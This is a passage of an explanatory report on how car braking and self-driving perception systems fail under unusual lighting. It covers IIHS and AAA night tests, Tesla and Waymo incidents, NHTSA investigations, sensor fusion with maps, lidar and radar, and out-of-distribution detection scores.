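Unusual patterns can also make complete braking systems in production cars fail. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 SUVs for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road at night. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. The researchers set the lighting at the crossing to 0, 10 or 20 lux. US federal guidance recommends 20 lux.

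The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The Subaru Forester hit it once in 53 runs. The table shows how much the Honda and the Mazda slowed on average with low beams, using figures from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

| Car and street lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
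| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% for a dummy in plain black but did not slow for the same dummy with reflective strips. The strips help human drivers recognise a person by showing how the limbs move. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the braking systems may have registered the strips as separate pieces instead of a whole person, but they did not examine the software. The Forester's only collision was also with a dummy wearing the strips, though the car had slowed by 82% before impact.

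The percentages are rough because the researchers made at most three runs for each combination of clothing, lighting and crossing direction. But neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the strips at any lighting level, which is unlikely to be chance.

All three cars had cameras and two also had radar. Kidd and Spivey do not say which two, but at least one of the cars that performed badly must have had radar, so having it did not guarantee that a car would brake for the dummy.

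The CR-V had previously earned an "advanced" rating in IIHS's standard night-time test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. A person under red floodlights is well outside those test conditions. In Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025), Greg Brannon, research director at the motoring organisation AAA, said carmakers are getting better at passing the standard tests but their systems are less effective outside them.

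AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) describes a similar night test that included a camera-only car, the 2025 Tesla Model 3. The cars approached the dummy at 40 km/h with low beams and no street lighting.

| Car | Runs without a collision, ordinary clothing | Runs without a collision, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
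| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

With five runs each, a difference of one or two could be chance, but the Tesla warned and braked in every run with high-visibility clothing, while the Accord did neither in any run. A camera-only system can therefore work with this kind of clothing, at least when the rest of the scene is plain.

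The Tesla's good result depended partly on the test driver, who released the accelerator within half a second of the collision warning. The electric motor then slowed the car, and the automatic brakes did not come on until it was about three metres from the dummy in ordinary clothing. A driver who ignored the warning might have had a different result.

### Crashes at emergency scenes

Nobody has shown that PaniCar caused any of the crashes that inspired the study. The four detectors were general-purpose models trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Feldman and colleagues had neither access to Tesla's own models nor footage from the crashes. Nassi told WIRED that he did not know why Teslas hit emergency vehicles, or whether the weakness still existed. Tesla's current software uses a single network to turn video into steering and may not apply a detection threshold, but bright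 flashes could still affect its driving.

Feldman and colleagues sent their findings to NHTSA, Tesla and the makers of the other cameras. NHTSA replied that it knew of driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" when emergency lights were flashing in the car's path, but it did not name the systems or explain the cause. Tesla thanked the researchers but said that "adversarial modifications to the environment" fell outside its reward programme for reported security flaws. The researchers had warned that an attacker could use such lights on purpose, but Tesla's reply did not address their main concern, which was ordinary emergency vehicles.

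Official findings on the earlier crashes focus on drivers' attention. NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021 with 11 crashes at scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones, according to Digital Trends. The investigation led to a recall of about 2.03 million Teslas in December 2023, because Autopilot did not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall. In April 2024, the agency began to examine whether the remedy was adequate, after cars that already had it had crashed.

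The table lists four later or better-documented crashes.

| Date and place | What the Tesla hit | Was driver assistance on? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018, Culver City, California | A fire truck across its lane, with its lights on | Yes, according to the driver and the car's data |
| June 2024, Fullerton, California | A police car at the scene of a fatal crash | The driver said so; police did not confirm it |
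| October 2025, South Barrington, Illinois | The rear of a police car | The driver said so; unconfirmed |
| October 2026, Fairfield, California | A patrol car in closed lanes, near flashing lights | The driver said so; unconfirmed |

The Culver City crash is the best documented of the four, but PaniCar is a poor explanation for it. Emergency lamps hardly affected the detectors in daylight, and the crash happened at 8:40 in the morning, according to *Car with automated vehicle controls crashes into fire truck*, a report by the NTSB, the US transport-accident investigator. The vehicle ahead changed lanes to avoid the fire truck, but the Tesla stayed in its lane, accelerated and hit the truck at about 31 mph (50 km/h). The NTSB blamed the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, along with a design that let the driver disengage from driving. The Teslas in these early crashes also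 had radar, and Feldman and colleagues say the radar's failure to prevent the crashes needs an explanation too.

Drivers' accounts are weak evidence that a driving system was on. Jalopnik's *Sleeping Driver Crashes Tesla Into Cop Car, Blames Autopilot Because Of Course* notes that the South Barrington driver, who admitted falling asleep, might have blamed Autopilot to avoid trouble.

The conditions of the Fairfield crash were much closer to those of the PaniCar experiments. Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were dealing with an earlier fatal crash on Interstate 80 and had closed four lanes with flares and cones. A Tesla drove into the closure at motorway speed and hit a patrol car, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*. The two officers inside were seriously injured. Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with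 Full Self-Driving on* reports that several emergency vehicles at the scene had their lights flashing. The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep and that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode.

Investigators have not independently confirmed that FSD was on at impact or established that a problem with the cameras' view caused the crash, Digital Trends reports. The highway patrol has not released the car's model or software version. By 20 October, police had not said whether the car gave any warnings or what technical data they had obtained, according to Infobae's *Un Tesla chocó contra una patrulla en California mientras su conductor dormía* (2026).

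Even if FSD was on, the flashing lights are only one possible explanation. The software may have detected the patrol car too late, or detected it and planned the wrong response. Glare hiding the patrol car also wouldn't explain why the Tesla drove past the cones and flares that closed the lanes. The car's data logs could show whether FSD was engaged, and perhaps when the software first detected the closure and the patrol car.

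## What maps, radar and lidar add to the camera

Red floodlights change the colours in a camera's image, but not the positions of the wall, the person in front of it, or the city's traffic signals. Radar, lidar and maps can therefore correct some of the camera's errors. In sensor fusion, software combines readings from different kinds of sensor into one estimate. Even a camera-only car can use a prior map, which stores the positions of traffic lights and other fixed features, because a map is not a sensor.

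The table shows how much each source could help with the four possible errors at the red-lit house.

| Error | Prior map | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bulb reported as a traffic light | Strong check: no signal at that spot | Weak: few pulses hit so small an object | Little help |
| Inflatable reported as a pedestrian | No help | Confirms that an object is there and locates it | Can measure movement |
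| Person in front of the red wall missed | No help | Strong check: the person is nearer than the wall | Some help, mainly if the person is moving |
| Real signal missed or misread | Shows that a signal exists, but not its colour | Cannot read the colour | Cannot read the colour |

Lidar and radar send out their own signals, so they work in pitch darkness or facing a low sun. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-CEO, made this point in a talk covered by Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). Radar also works through fog, rain and snow, and it measures speed directly from the Doppler effect, the change in a wave's frequency when it bounces off a moving object.

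### Projecting a map into the image

A prior map is the best defence against a phantom traffic light, because real signals rarely move and a map can list nearly all of them. *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (Possatti, Guidolini et al., 2019) describes one way to build and use such a map.

Someone first drives the route while the car records camera and lidar data. A detector marks the traffic lights in the recording, and software groups the lidar points inside the detector's boxes to find each light's 3D position. A person then deletes false detections and any signals that don't apply to the route. If the detector marked a string of Christmas bulbs, this person could remove it.

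When the car later comes within 100 metres of a mapped signal, the software calculates where that signal should appear in the camera's image. It uses the car's position and heading to work out how far the signal is to the right of the camera (X), above it (Y) and ahead of it (Z). For a level camera that faces straight ahead, the pixel coordinates are then

u = u₀ + f · X/Z and v = v₀ − f · Y/Z

Here (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image and f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose the image measures 2,880 by 1,920 pixels and f is 2,000. A signal 40 metres ahead, 3 metres to the right and 4 metres above the camera should appear at (1590, 760).

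Possatti and colleagues allow for errors by drawing a sphere with a radius of 1.5 metres around each mapped signal. In this example, the sphere appears as a circle with a radius of 75 pixels, which covers about 0.3% of the image. The software discards every detection whose centre lies outside the circles. It then acts on the colour of the remaining detection closest to a mapped position.

Most of the bulbs on the house would fail this test. Suppose the house is 20 metres behind the signal. A bulb 6 metres to the right and 3 metres up appears 112 pixels from the mapped position, so the software discards it. But a bulb on a higher gutter, 5 metres to the right and 5 metres up, appears only 37 pixels away and passes. The filter compares positions in a flat image, where a bulb behind the signal can appear beside it. If the detector also finds the real signal, the software will normally choose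 that detection because it is closer to the mapped position. If the detector misses the real signal, the car will respond to the bulb as if it were the signal.

The filter also becomes less selective as the car approaches. When the signal is 10 metres away and the house is 30, the circle covers an area with a 4.5-metre radius on the front of the house.

Possatti and colleagues report that the method picked out the relevant lights on five routes in the Brazilian city of Vitória. They did not study night-time recognition, so the results provide no direct evidence about decorated houses after dark.

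### New lights, old maps and a lost car

The method depends on the car knowing its position and heading. Possatti and colleagues found that GPS alone was often not accurate enough, so their car matches its lidar readings to a stored map of its surroundings. This keeps the position error within 0.28 metres along the road and 0.14 metres across it. A heading error of one degree moves the expected position of a signal 100 metres away by about 1.75 metres, which is enough to put the real signal outside its circle.

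If the software discards every detection, the car treats the signal as switched off and slows down, stopping if necessary. A signal that the city has removed but the map still shows would therefore make the car stop unnecessarily. A new signal that is not yet on the map is more dangerous, because the software runs the detector only near mapped signals and might never check for the new red light.

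Wu and colleagues' tracker for the University of Toronto's car copes better with outdated maps. It runs the detector first, then matches the detections to mapped signals. It tracks detections even if they match nothing on the map, but doesn't track mapped signals without a matching detection. This lets the car respond to a new traffic light, but if the detector mistakes a red bulb for a traffic light, the software tracks that too.

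The Toronto system estimates the distance to an unmapped light from the size of its box, assuming the light has a standard size. This could help distinguish the bulb from a traffic light. Suppose the detector draws a box around a 3-centimetre bulb 40 metres away, and the software assumes a housing 1 metre tall. It will place the light about 1,300 metres away. After the car drives 20 metres closer, the estimate will drop to about 670 metres. Real traffic lights stay in place, so software could reject objects whose estimated positions jump in this way. The glow around a bright bulb would make its box larger and the jump smaller.

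### How strongly the map should count

Bayes' rule offers a middle course between ignoring unmapped lights and accepting all of them. It combines the prior, which is the probability of a traffic light before the camera's evidence, with the strength of that evidence. Suppose the detector's output is 50 times as likely if a traffic light is there as if there isn't one. With a prior of p, the probability of a light is then

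50p / (50p + 1 − p)

If the map gives a 50% chance of a traffic light at a spot (p = 0.5), the camera's detection raises that chance to about 98%. At a gutter where the map shows no light, p might be 0.001, and the same detection raises it to only about 5%. Only the first result justifies stopping, even though the camera's output is identical in both cases.

The prior has to reflect how often the map is wrong. At roadworks, where temporary signals are common, a prior of 0.1 might be reasonable, and the same detection would then give about an 85% probability that the signal is real. Discarding every detection outside the mapped circles means using a prior of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

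The calculation also goes wrong if the software treats each frame as independent evidence, because repeated views of the same bulb are not independent. A second frame with the same detection would then raise the probability from 5% to 71%, and a third to 99%.

### People and inflatable figures

A map of fixed features doesn't help detect pedestrians, but lidar does. If a person is 18 metres from the car and the red-lit wall behind them is 25 metres from it, lidar measures the 7-metre difference whatever colour the light is.

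Lidar's range limits how much it helps. *Zeus* (Burnett, Qian and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier University of Toronto car, from 2019, whose lidar was rated for 120 metres. In practice it detected vehicles out to about 80 metres and pedestrians to only about 40. A car travelling at 50 km/h takes almost three seconds to cover 40 metres, which is enough time to stop, but at 100 km/h it takes less than a second and a half. Newer lidars probably do better.

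Lidar is much less useful for the inflatable snowman. The snowman is a real object about the size of a person, so lidar would confirm that something is there. A system that only checked whether its sensors agreed might become more confident in the wrong label. Lidar can still show that the figure is four metres back from the kerb and that its base never moves, which would help the software predict that it won't step into the road.

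Radar's response to lawn inflatables is uncertain. Thin fabric full of air probably reflects radio waves weakly, though wet fabric or the fan in the base might reflect more. Radar could also register an inflatable's swaying as movement. These effects would be easy to measure with a few inflatables in a car park.

Lidar helps more with phantoms that appear where there is no solid object. In the cemetery videos, it might have shown empty space where the car's screen showed a person. For a picture on a billboard, it could show a flat surface high above the road. Radar alone may not be enough there, because a billboard is solid and can return an echo. The Li Auto car that braked for a picture of a truck had radar.

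### When both sensors miss the same person

Two sensors are much safer than one if they rarely fail together. Suppose the camera misses a pedestrian in 1 of every 1,000 encounters and the lidar in 1 of every 100. If the failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 1 of every 100,000 encounters.

Suppose a tenth of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the lidar miss. Out of a million encounters, the camera misses 1,000 people. The lidar misses the 100 with a shared cause, plus about 1 in 100 of the other 900. That makes about 109 joint misses, or 1 in 9,200 encounters, which is about 11 times the rate if the failures were independent.

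| Share of camera misses with a common cause | Both miss, if lidar misses 1 in 100 | Both miss, if lidar misses 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

Once a tenth of the misses have a common cause, making the lidar ten times better barely changes the result. Engineers would gain more by finding and removing the common causes.

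Red light should rarely make the camera and lidar fail together, because it affects the camera's colours but not the lidar's distance measurements. The same is probably true of the flashing lamps in the PaniCar experiments. A large inflatable at the decorated house is a more likely cause of joint failure, because it could hide the pedestrian from every sensor on the car. Mud or heavy spray could also cover both the camera and the lidar.

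The fusion software may also cause the whole system to repeat the camera's mistakes. If the camera was nearly always right in the training data, a network may learn to give the lidar little weight, and then miss a person whom the lidar detected but the camera did not. Engineers can check for this by blanking or tinting the camera images in recorded drives and counting how many people the whole system still detects.

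### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Elon Musk's main argument is that extra sensors create conflicts. In an August 2025 post, which Electrek reproduced, he asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He said this ambiguity increases risk and that Tesla had turned off its cars' radars to improve safety. Tesla engineers had reportedly tried to persuade him to keep radar, but he overruled them.

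Sensors do conflict, and simple rules handle this badly. If a car brakes whenever either sensor reports a person, it also brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both agree, it misses everyone that either sensor misses. At the miss rates above, it would miss about 1 person in 91, about 11 times as many as the camera alone would miss.

When sensors disagree, software can give more weight to whichever is more reliable in the current conditions, so lidar could count for more when the camera's red channel has clipped. Dolgov said that at Waymo each type of sensor has its own encoder, a network that processes its raw data, and that the system then merges the results into a single view. He described the sensors as "not backups to each other". Weighting sensors by conditions is a good answer to Musk in principle, but the system has to learn the right weights, and it may have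 few red-lit houses to learn from.

Musk also claimed that Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways because of sensor conflicts. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on Phoenix highways since 2024 with an employee behind the wheel, although it did not yet carry paying customers on them.

Tesla's second argument is that people drive with their eyes. According to Crypto News Navigator, Ashok Elluswamy said at a conference in January 2026 that self-driving is an AI problem, not a sensor problem. Dolgov partly agrees. He called human drivers a "proof of existence" and said cameras are a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching human performance. But he argued that progress with "weak sensing" levels off too early for a company that wants to do much better than people.

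Elluswamy's argument fits some errors at the red-lit house better than others. A person could recognise the bulb from the image, so mistaking it for a traffic light is mainly an AI problem. If clipping and later processing have removed the contrast between a person's jacket and a wall, the loss is a sensor problem. A better network can't recover that contrast from the same frame, though it could use earlier frames or the person's movement.

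Dolgov supported his case with examples in which lidar detected people the cameras could barely see, including a pedestrian in a Phoenix dust storm and children chasing dogs across an unlit street. These show that lidar can help, but Waymo chose the examples, and Electrek's account of the talk includes no measurements of where a camera-only system's performance would level off. Dolgov also acknowledged that more sensors add complexity, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026).

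Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, has also taken Waymo's side. He told an interviewer that lidar "will see exactly what's in front of you" when a camera is blinded, Fortune (2025) reported. This overstates the case, since the Toronto car's lidar lost pedestrians at a third of its rated range. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai makes the more modest claim that lidar and radar matter for safety "under all conditions" (Mathews, 2025, *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*).

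Tesla's third argument for using only cameras is cost. Its cars have fewer than ten cameras each. According to Crypto News Navigator, a Waymo robotaxi has 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars. Waymo's next version will have 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars.

Prices have fallen a long way, though. The Toronto students' sensors and computers cost 175,000 Canadian dollars. By 2025, according to Teslarati, Uber's chief executive was saying that a solid-state lidar, which has no spinning parts, costs $500. Electrek has heard that a complete Waymo vehicle will soon cost about $60,000, and estimates that using only cameras saves around $20,000 per car. An extra $20,000 is a lot for a private buyer, but a robotaxi company can spread it over years of fares.

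The results from Tesla's robotaxis are still hard to interpret. Electrek, which is critical of Tesla, says that, based on the company's data, they crash about three times as often as human drivers, even with safety monitors on board. By August 2026, Tesla had driven only 380,000 miles without anyone supervising. Human drivers would have about one injury crash over that distance at the rate Waymo uses for them in Austin, 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. Only a very large difference between Tesla's driverless cars and human drivers would show up in so few miles.

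### Unusual scenes that stalled Waymo's cars

Cars with several kinds of sensor also get stuck in strange scenes. The closest match to a decorated house comes from the holiday boat parade in Venice, Los Angeles, where residents decorate their boats. On 14 December 2025, a Waymo car stopped in front of a narrow canal bridge and blocked the street for about 45 minutes. The Daily Dot reported that the street had only one lane, so the drivers behind could neither pass nor turn round.

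The cause is unknown. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Paralyzed By Venice Canal Parade* suggests that the car may have treated the boats passing under the low bridge as obstacles. An eyewitness quoted in Wilkins's *Waymo Paralyzed by Parade, Blocks Traffic for 45 Minutes* blamed the number of pedestrians nearby, though they weren't directly in the way. Neither explanation involves the decorations. The poster of one video said the car kept moving forward, giving up and backing away, which suggests that its assessment of the bridge kept changing.

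In May 2026, residents of a dead-end street in Atlanta tried to block the empty Waymo cars that kept driving in to turn round. They put a children's road sign in the street, which Carscoops describes as a fluorescent green figure of a child crossing. One neighbour told WSB-TV that eight cars were stuck at one point while trying to turn round. Artvoice's *Waymo Cars Invaded An Atlanta Neighborhood And Residents Fought Back* reports that Waymo said it had fixed the routing that sent the cars there, but gave no technical explanation.

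The sign was a real object in the road, so the cars were right not to drive over it. The harder part seems to have been turning several cars around in a small space. It isn't known whether they also misread the sign's meaning.

In a third case, made public in November 2026, an Atlanta pastor filmed his first Waymo ride. The car stopped at a car park exit where a row of chains hung from a height bar, then began a three-point turn and stopped sideways across the road. A remote worker tried to help but said the car was "not taking my suggestion", according to Attack of the Fanboy. The account comes only from the passenger's video, and Waymo has not confirmed that the chains were the cause.

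If hanging chains caused the problem, more lidar would not have solved it, because the chains are real objects and the car has to recognise that it can safely pass under them. It also can't treat all chains as harmless, as Waymo has recalled cars that hit gates and chains. Similarly, all the sensors can detect an inflatable snowman, but that doesn't determine what the car should do about it.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic signals, and Waymo cars froze and blocked traffic. Waymo said its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requests a "confirmation check" from remote staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The company also said its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals during the outage, and it promised a software update. Lidar could locate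 the dark signals but couldn't determine whose turn it was to go.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the most detailed crash record of any driverless fleet. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas of the United States. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
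|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, while human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and the human injury rate for crashes that people don't report to the police, but it doesn't adjust for the time of day.

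An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), supports the main finding. It used official reports of Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. There were 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas.

Unnecessary braking can cause rear-end crashes. In their data on two-vehicle collisions, Waymo cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human drivers, though with only 13 cases the difference could be chance. If Waymo's cars brake for objects that aren't there, they still have not had more of these crashes per mile than human drivers.

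This is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people do, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from lidar and radar. The president of IIHS, which carried out the study, noted in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that human drivers can be drunk, drowsy or distracted. A camera-only car would avoid those failings too. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) add that the human figures include many older cars, so part of the gap may reflect good automatic braking.

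Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, according to Quartz (2026). Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside, so fewer people could have been hurt.

In the same study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers had no figures for miles driven after dark, so this difference doesn't show that Waymo's cars perform worse in the dark. A robotaxi fleet may do more of its driving at night.

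Crash totals also leave out most of what happened at the canal bridge and the car park, because they don't count incidents such as a car waiting 45 minutes at a bridge. Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that dashboards of such totals can work as publicity that plays down rare situations, traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae.

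To measure what lidar and radar contribute, a company would have to compare two versions of the same car on the same roads, one with those sensors and one without, each trained for the sensors it has. Replaying recorded drives would be a safer start. The company could measure how much later the camera-only version detects each pedestrian, but it couldn't fully determine how other road users would have reacted if the car had driven differently.

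## How a car can notice that its cameras are unreliable

When lidar detects a person and the camera doesn't, the software has a reason to distrust the camera. A camera-only car can't make this comparison, so its software has to work out from the pictures alone whether they are good enough to drive by. Glare, fog or a dirty lens can spoil a picture, and even a clear picture can show something unlike anything in the training data.

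A driving system that misreads a decorated house usually has a clear picture of it. The bulbs, gutter and snowman all appear sharply, so a check for poor image quality finds nothing wrong. But nearly all the public evidence about production cars concerns poor image quality.

### Spotting a spoiled picture

Engineers call this degradation detection. The simplest methods measure the picture itself. Software can count clipped pixels, measure how sharp the edges are, or look for a blurred patch that stays in the same part of the frame while the car moves. Such a patch is probably dirt. The software can also run a classifier trained on labelled pictures of fog, glare and dust.

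The red-lit house might pass all of these checks even if the floodlights had clipped the red channel across the whole wall. In a camera with a 50-degree view, a house 12 metres wide and 6 metres high fills about 1% of the frame from 100 metres away and about 14% from 30 metres. A check of overall brightness can also miss strong red light, because the usual formula gives the red channel a weight of about 21%. A pixel with maximum red and no green or blue therefore counts as fairly dark. Software that counted clipped pixels separately for each channel and each part of the frame would find the clipped area.

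### Nine crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD in poor visibility is the main source on how well degradation detection works in cars on the road. The agency opened the investigation (PE24031) on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes. In one, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian. The other three involved Model 3s, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

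On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. By then it had counted nine crashes, including one that was fatal and one that caused an injury, and it was examining six more incidents. According to NHTSA, the alleged defect is that FSD fails to detect its own degraded state and "to warn the driver appropriately". A car whose cameras failed in fog would not have this defect if it warned the driver in time.

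NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers included further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla built its degradation detection when it began removing radar in mid-2021. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024. The next day, the company began developing an update to the detection system. When NHTSA upgraded the case almost two years later, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

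Nine crashes can't show how often the system fails, because there is no crash to report when a warning comes in time and the driver takes over. The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying such crashes consistently.

Owners did not bring this problem to NHTSA's attention. The agency's list of consumer complaints for the case, *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026), is empty, whereas complaints supplied most of the incidents in its red-light investigation, PE25012. It is much harder for a driver to notice a missing warning than a car running a red light.

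### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information in a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The letter defines reduced visibility broadly enough to include "light sources that inhibit the vehicle partial automation system from properly classifying objects", provided the car cannot clear the problem itself. According to a footnote, the car may be able to clear some problems, for example by using its headlights in darkness or changing the exposure when light shines into the camera.

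The letter's examples are glare, fog and airborne dust, and there is no sign that NHTSA has decorations in mind. Still, a red floodlight that pointed at the road and hid a pedestrian could fit the definition. A literal reading could also include a string of bulbs that the software mistakes for a traffic signal.

In its letter, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, alert the driver and disengage. If, for example, the system takes one second to recognise the problem and another half-second to alert the driver, who then takes two seconds to look up and brake, a car travelling at 100 km/h covers 97 metres before it begins to slow. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, and that answer would be the most useful for understanding how it handles unusual lighting.

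NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. It asks how Tesla has reduced false braking in poor visibility since April 2023, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards, which is the same trade-off as in setting a detection threshold.

According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that its "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The agency is now asking Tesla for a technical description, test results, a list of the hardware and software versions that use the feature, and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash. If the feature passes raw sensor data to the network, it avoids the losses that ordinary image processing causes. But it can't restore detail that the sensor itself has clipped, so "eliminates"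 is probably too strong.

Tesla has not publicly explained what its Vision Failsafe Ranker is. NHTSA asks about it alongside an older "Legacy Vision Failsafe", and requests the size of each training set, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, the classification threshold, and the counts of correct and false results. These questions suggest that both are trained classifiers that decide when a picture is too poor to rely on. If so, they are likely to work best in the conditions covered by their training sets, which may not include a wall under red floodlights. NHTSA also asks whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds because of photon counting, which could matter because a threshold set for one kind of picture may be wrong for another.

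Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" during the first phase of the investigation. The agency says the document appears "particularly relevant" to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and it wants the related emails, meeting notes and test records. The document is not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that it "almost certainly" shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss, but this is a guess from the title. Radar could also have helped by detecting a vehicle that the cameras had not reported, which would reveal that the cameras were impaired.

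Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us" and false braking, and for the photon-counting test records (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The answer about the Vision Failsafe Ranker was still due on 12 August. By early December 2026, no answers had appeared publicly, and there was no sign of a recall or of NHTSA closing the case.

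Much of the information about how Tesla's cars detect unreliable cameras may never become public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asks NHTSA to withhold material from a presentation on photon counting. Tesla also requested confidentiality for another response in full, so it has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). NHTSA typically finishes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, which would be about September 2027. The agency then either closes the case or seeks a recall.

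### Scores for unfamiliar things

A classifier can learn to recognise glare and fog from examples, but developers can't collect examples of situations they didn't anticipate. To detect those, researchers calculate an out-of-distribution score, which estimates how far an input is from the training data. Four such scores are common, and each works differently.

The simplest is the highest class probability, which is the largest of the softmax shares described earlier. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the raw scores, then

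highest probability = max over i of e^(fᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ)

The software raises an alarm when the highest softmax probability is low. But softmax only compares the classes with each other, so adding 5 to every raw score doesn't change the probabilities.

An energy score keeps the information that this comparison throws away:

E = −ln Σⱼ e^(fⱼ)

Large raw scores give a very negative energy, which suggests that the object is familiar. The software raises an alarm when the energy is too high. The table uses invented raw scores for traffic light, background, vehicle and pedestrian, in that order.

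| Object | Raw scores | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic light | 10, 2, 1, −1 | 0.999 | −10.0 |
| Red bulb, uncertain detection | 2, 1, 0.5, −1 | 0.61 | −2.5 |
| Red bulb, confident detection | 4, 0, −1, −2 | 0.97 | −4.0 |

An alarm for any probability below 0.9 would catch the bulb with the low probability but miss the one with the high probability. An alarm for any energy above −6 would catch both. This example uses numbers chosen to favour energy. If a bulb produced a raw score of 10 for traffic light, both methods would miss it.

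Distance in feature space uses an earlier stage of the network. Before a detector scores the classes, it turns each region of the picture into a list of numbers called features. Engineers can record the average features of each class in the training data, and then measure how far a new object is from the nearest average:

D = min over c of √((z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c))

z is the object's list of features, μ_c is the average for class c, and S describes how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. Suppose there are two unrelated features, and traffic lights average 10 on the first and 4 on the second, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. A real traffic light at 11 and 4.5 is one standard deviation away on each, so D = √(1 + 1) = 1.4. A bulb at 9 and 7 is one standard deviation away on the first feature and six on the second, so D = √(1 + 36) = 6.1.

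This works only if the detector has some feature that distinguishes bulbs from traffic lights. A detector that has learned the shortcut "small, red, glowing and high up" may have no feature for the housing or the pole. The bulb would then be close to the average traffic light, so the shortcut that made the detector misread the bulb would also make the monitor treat it as familiar.

The last approach is to train several models separately and measure how much they disagree:

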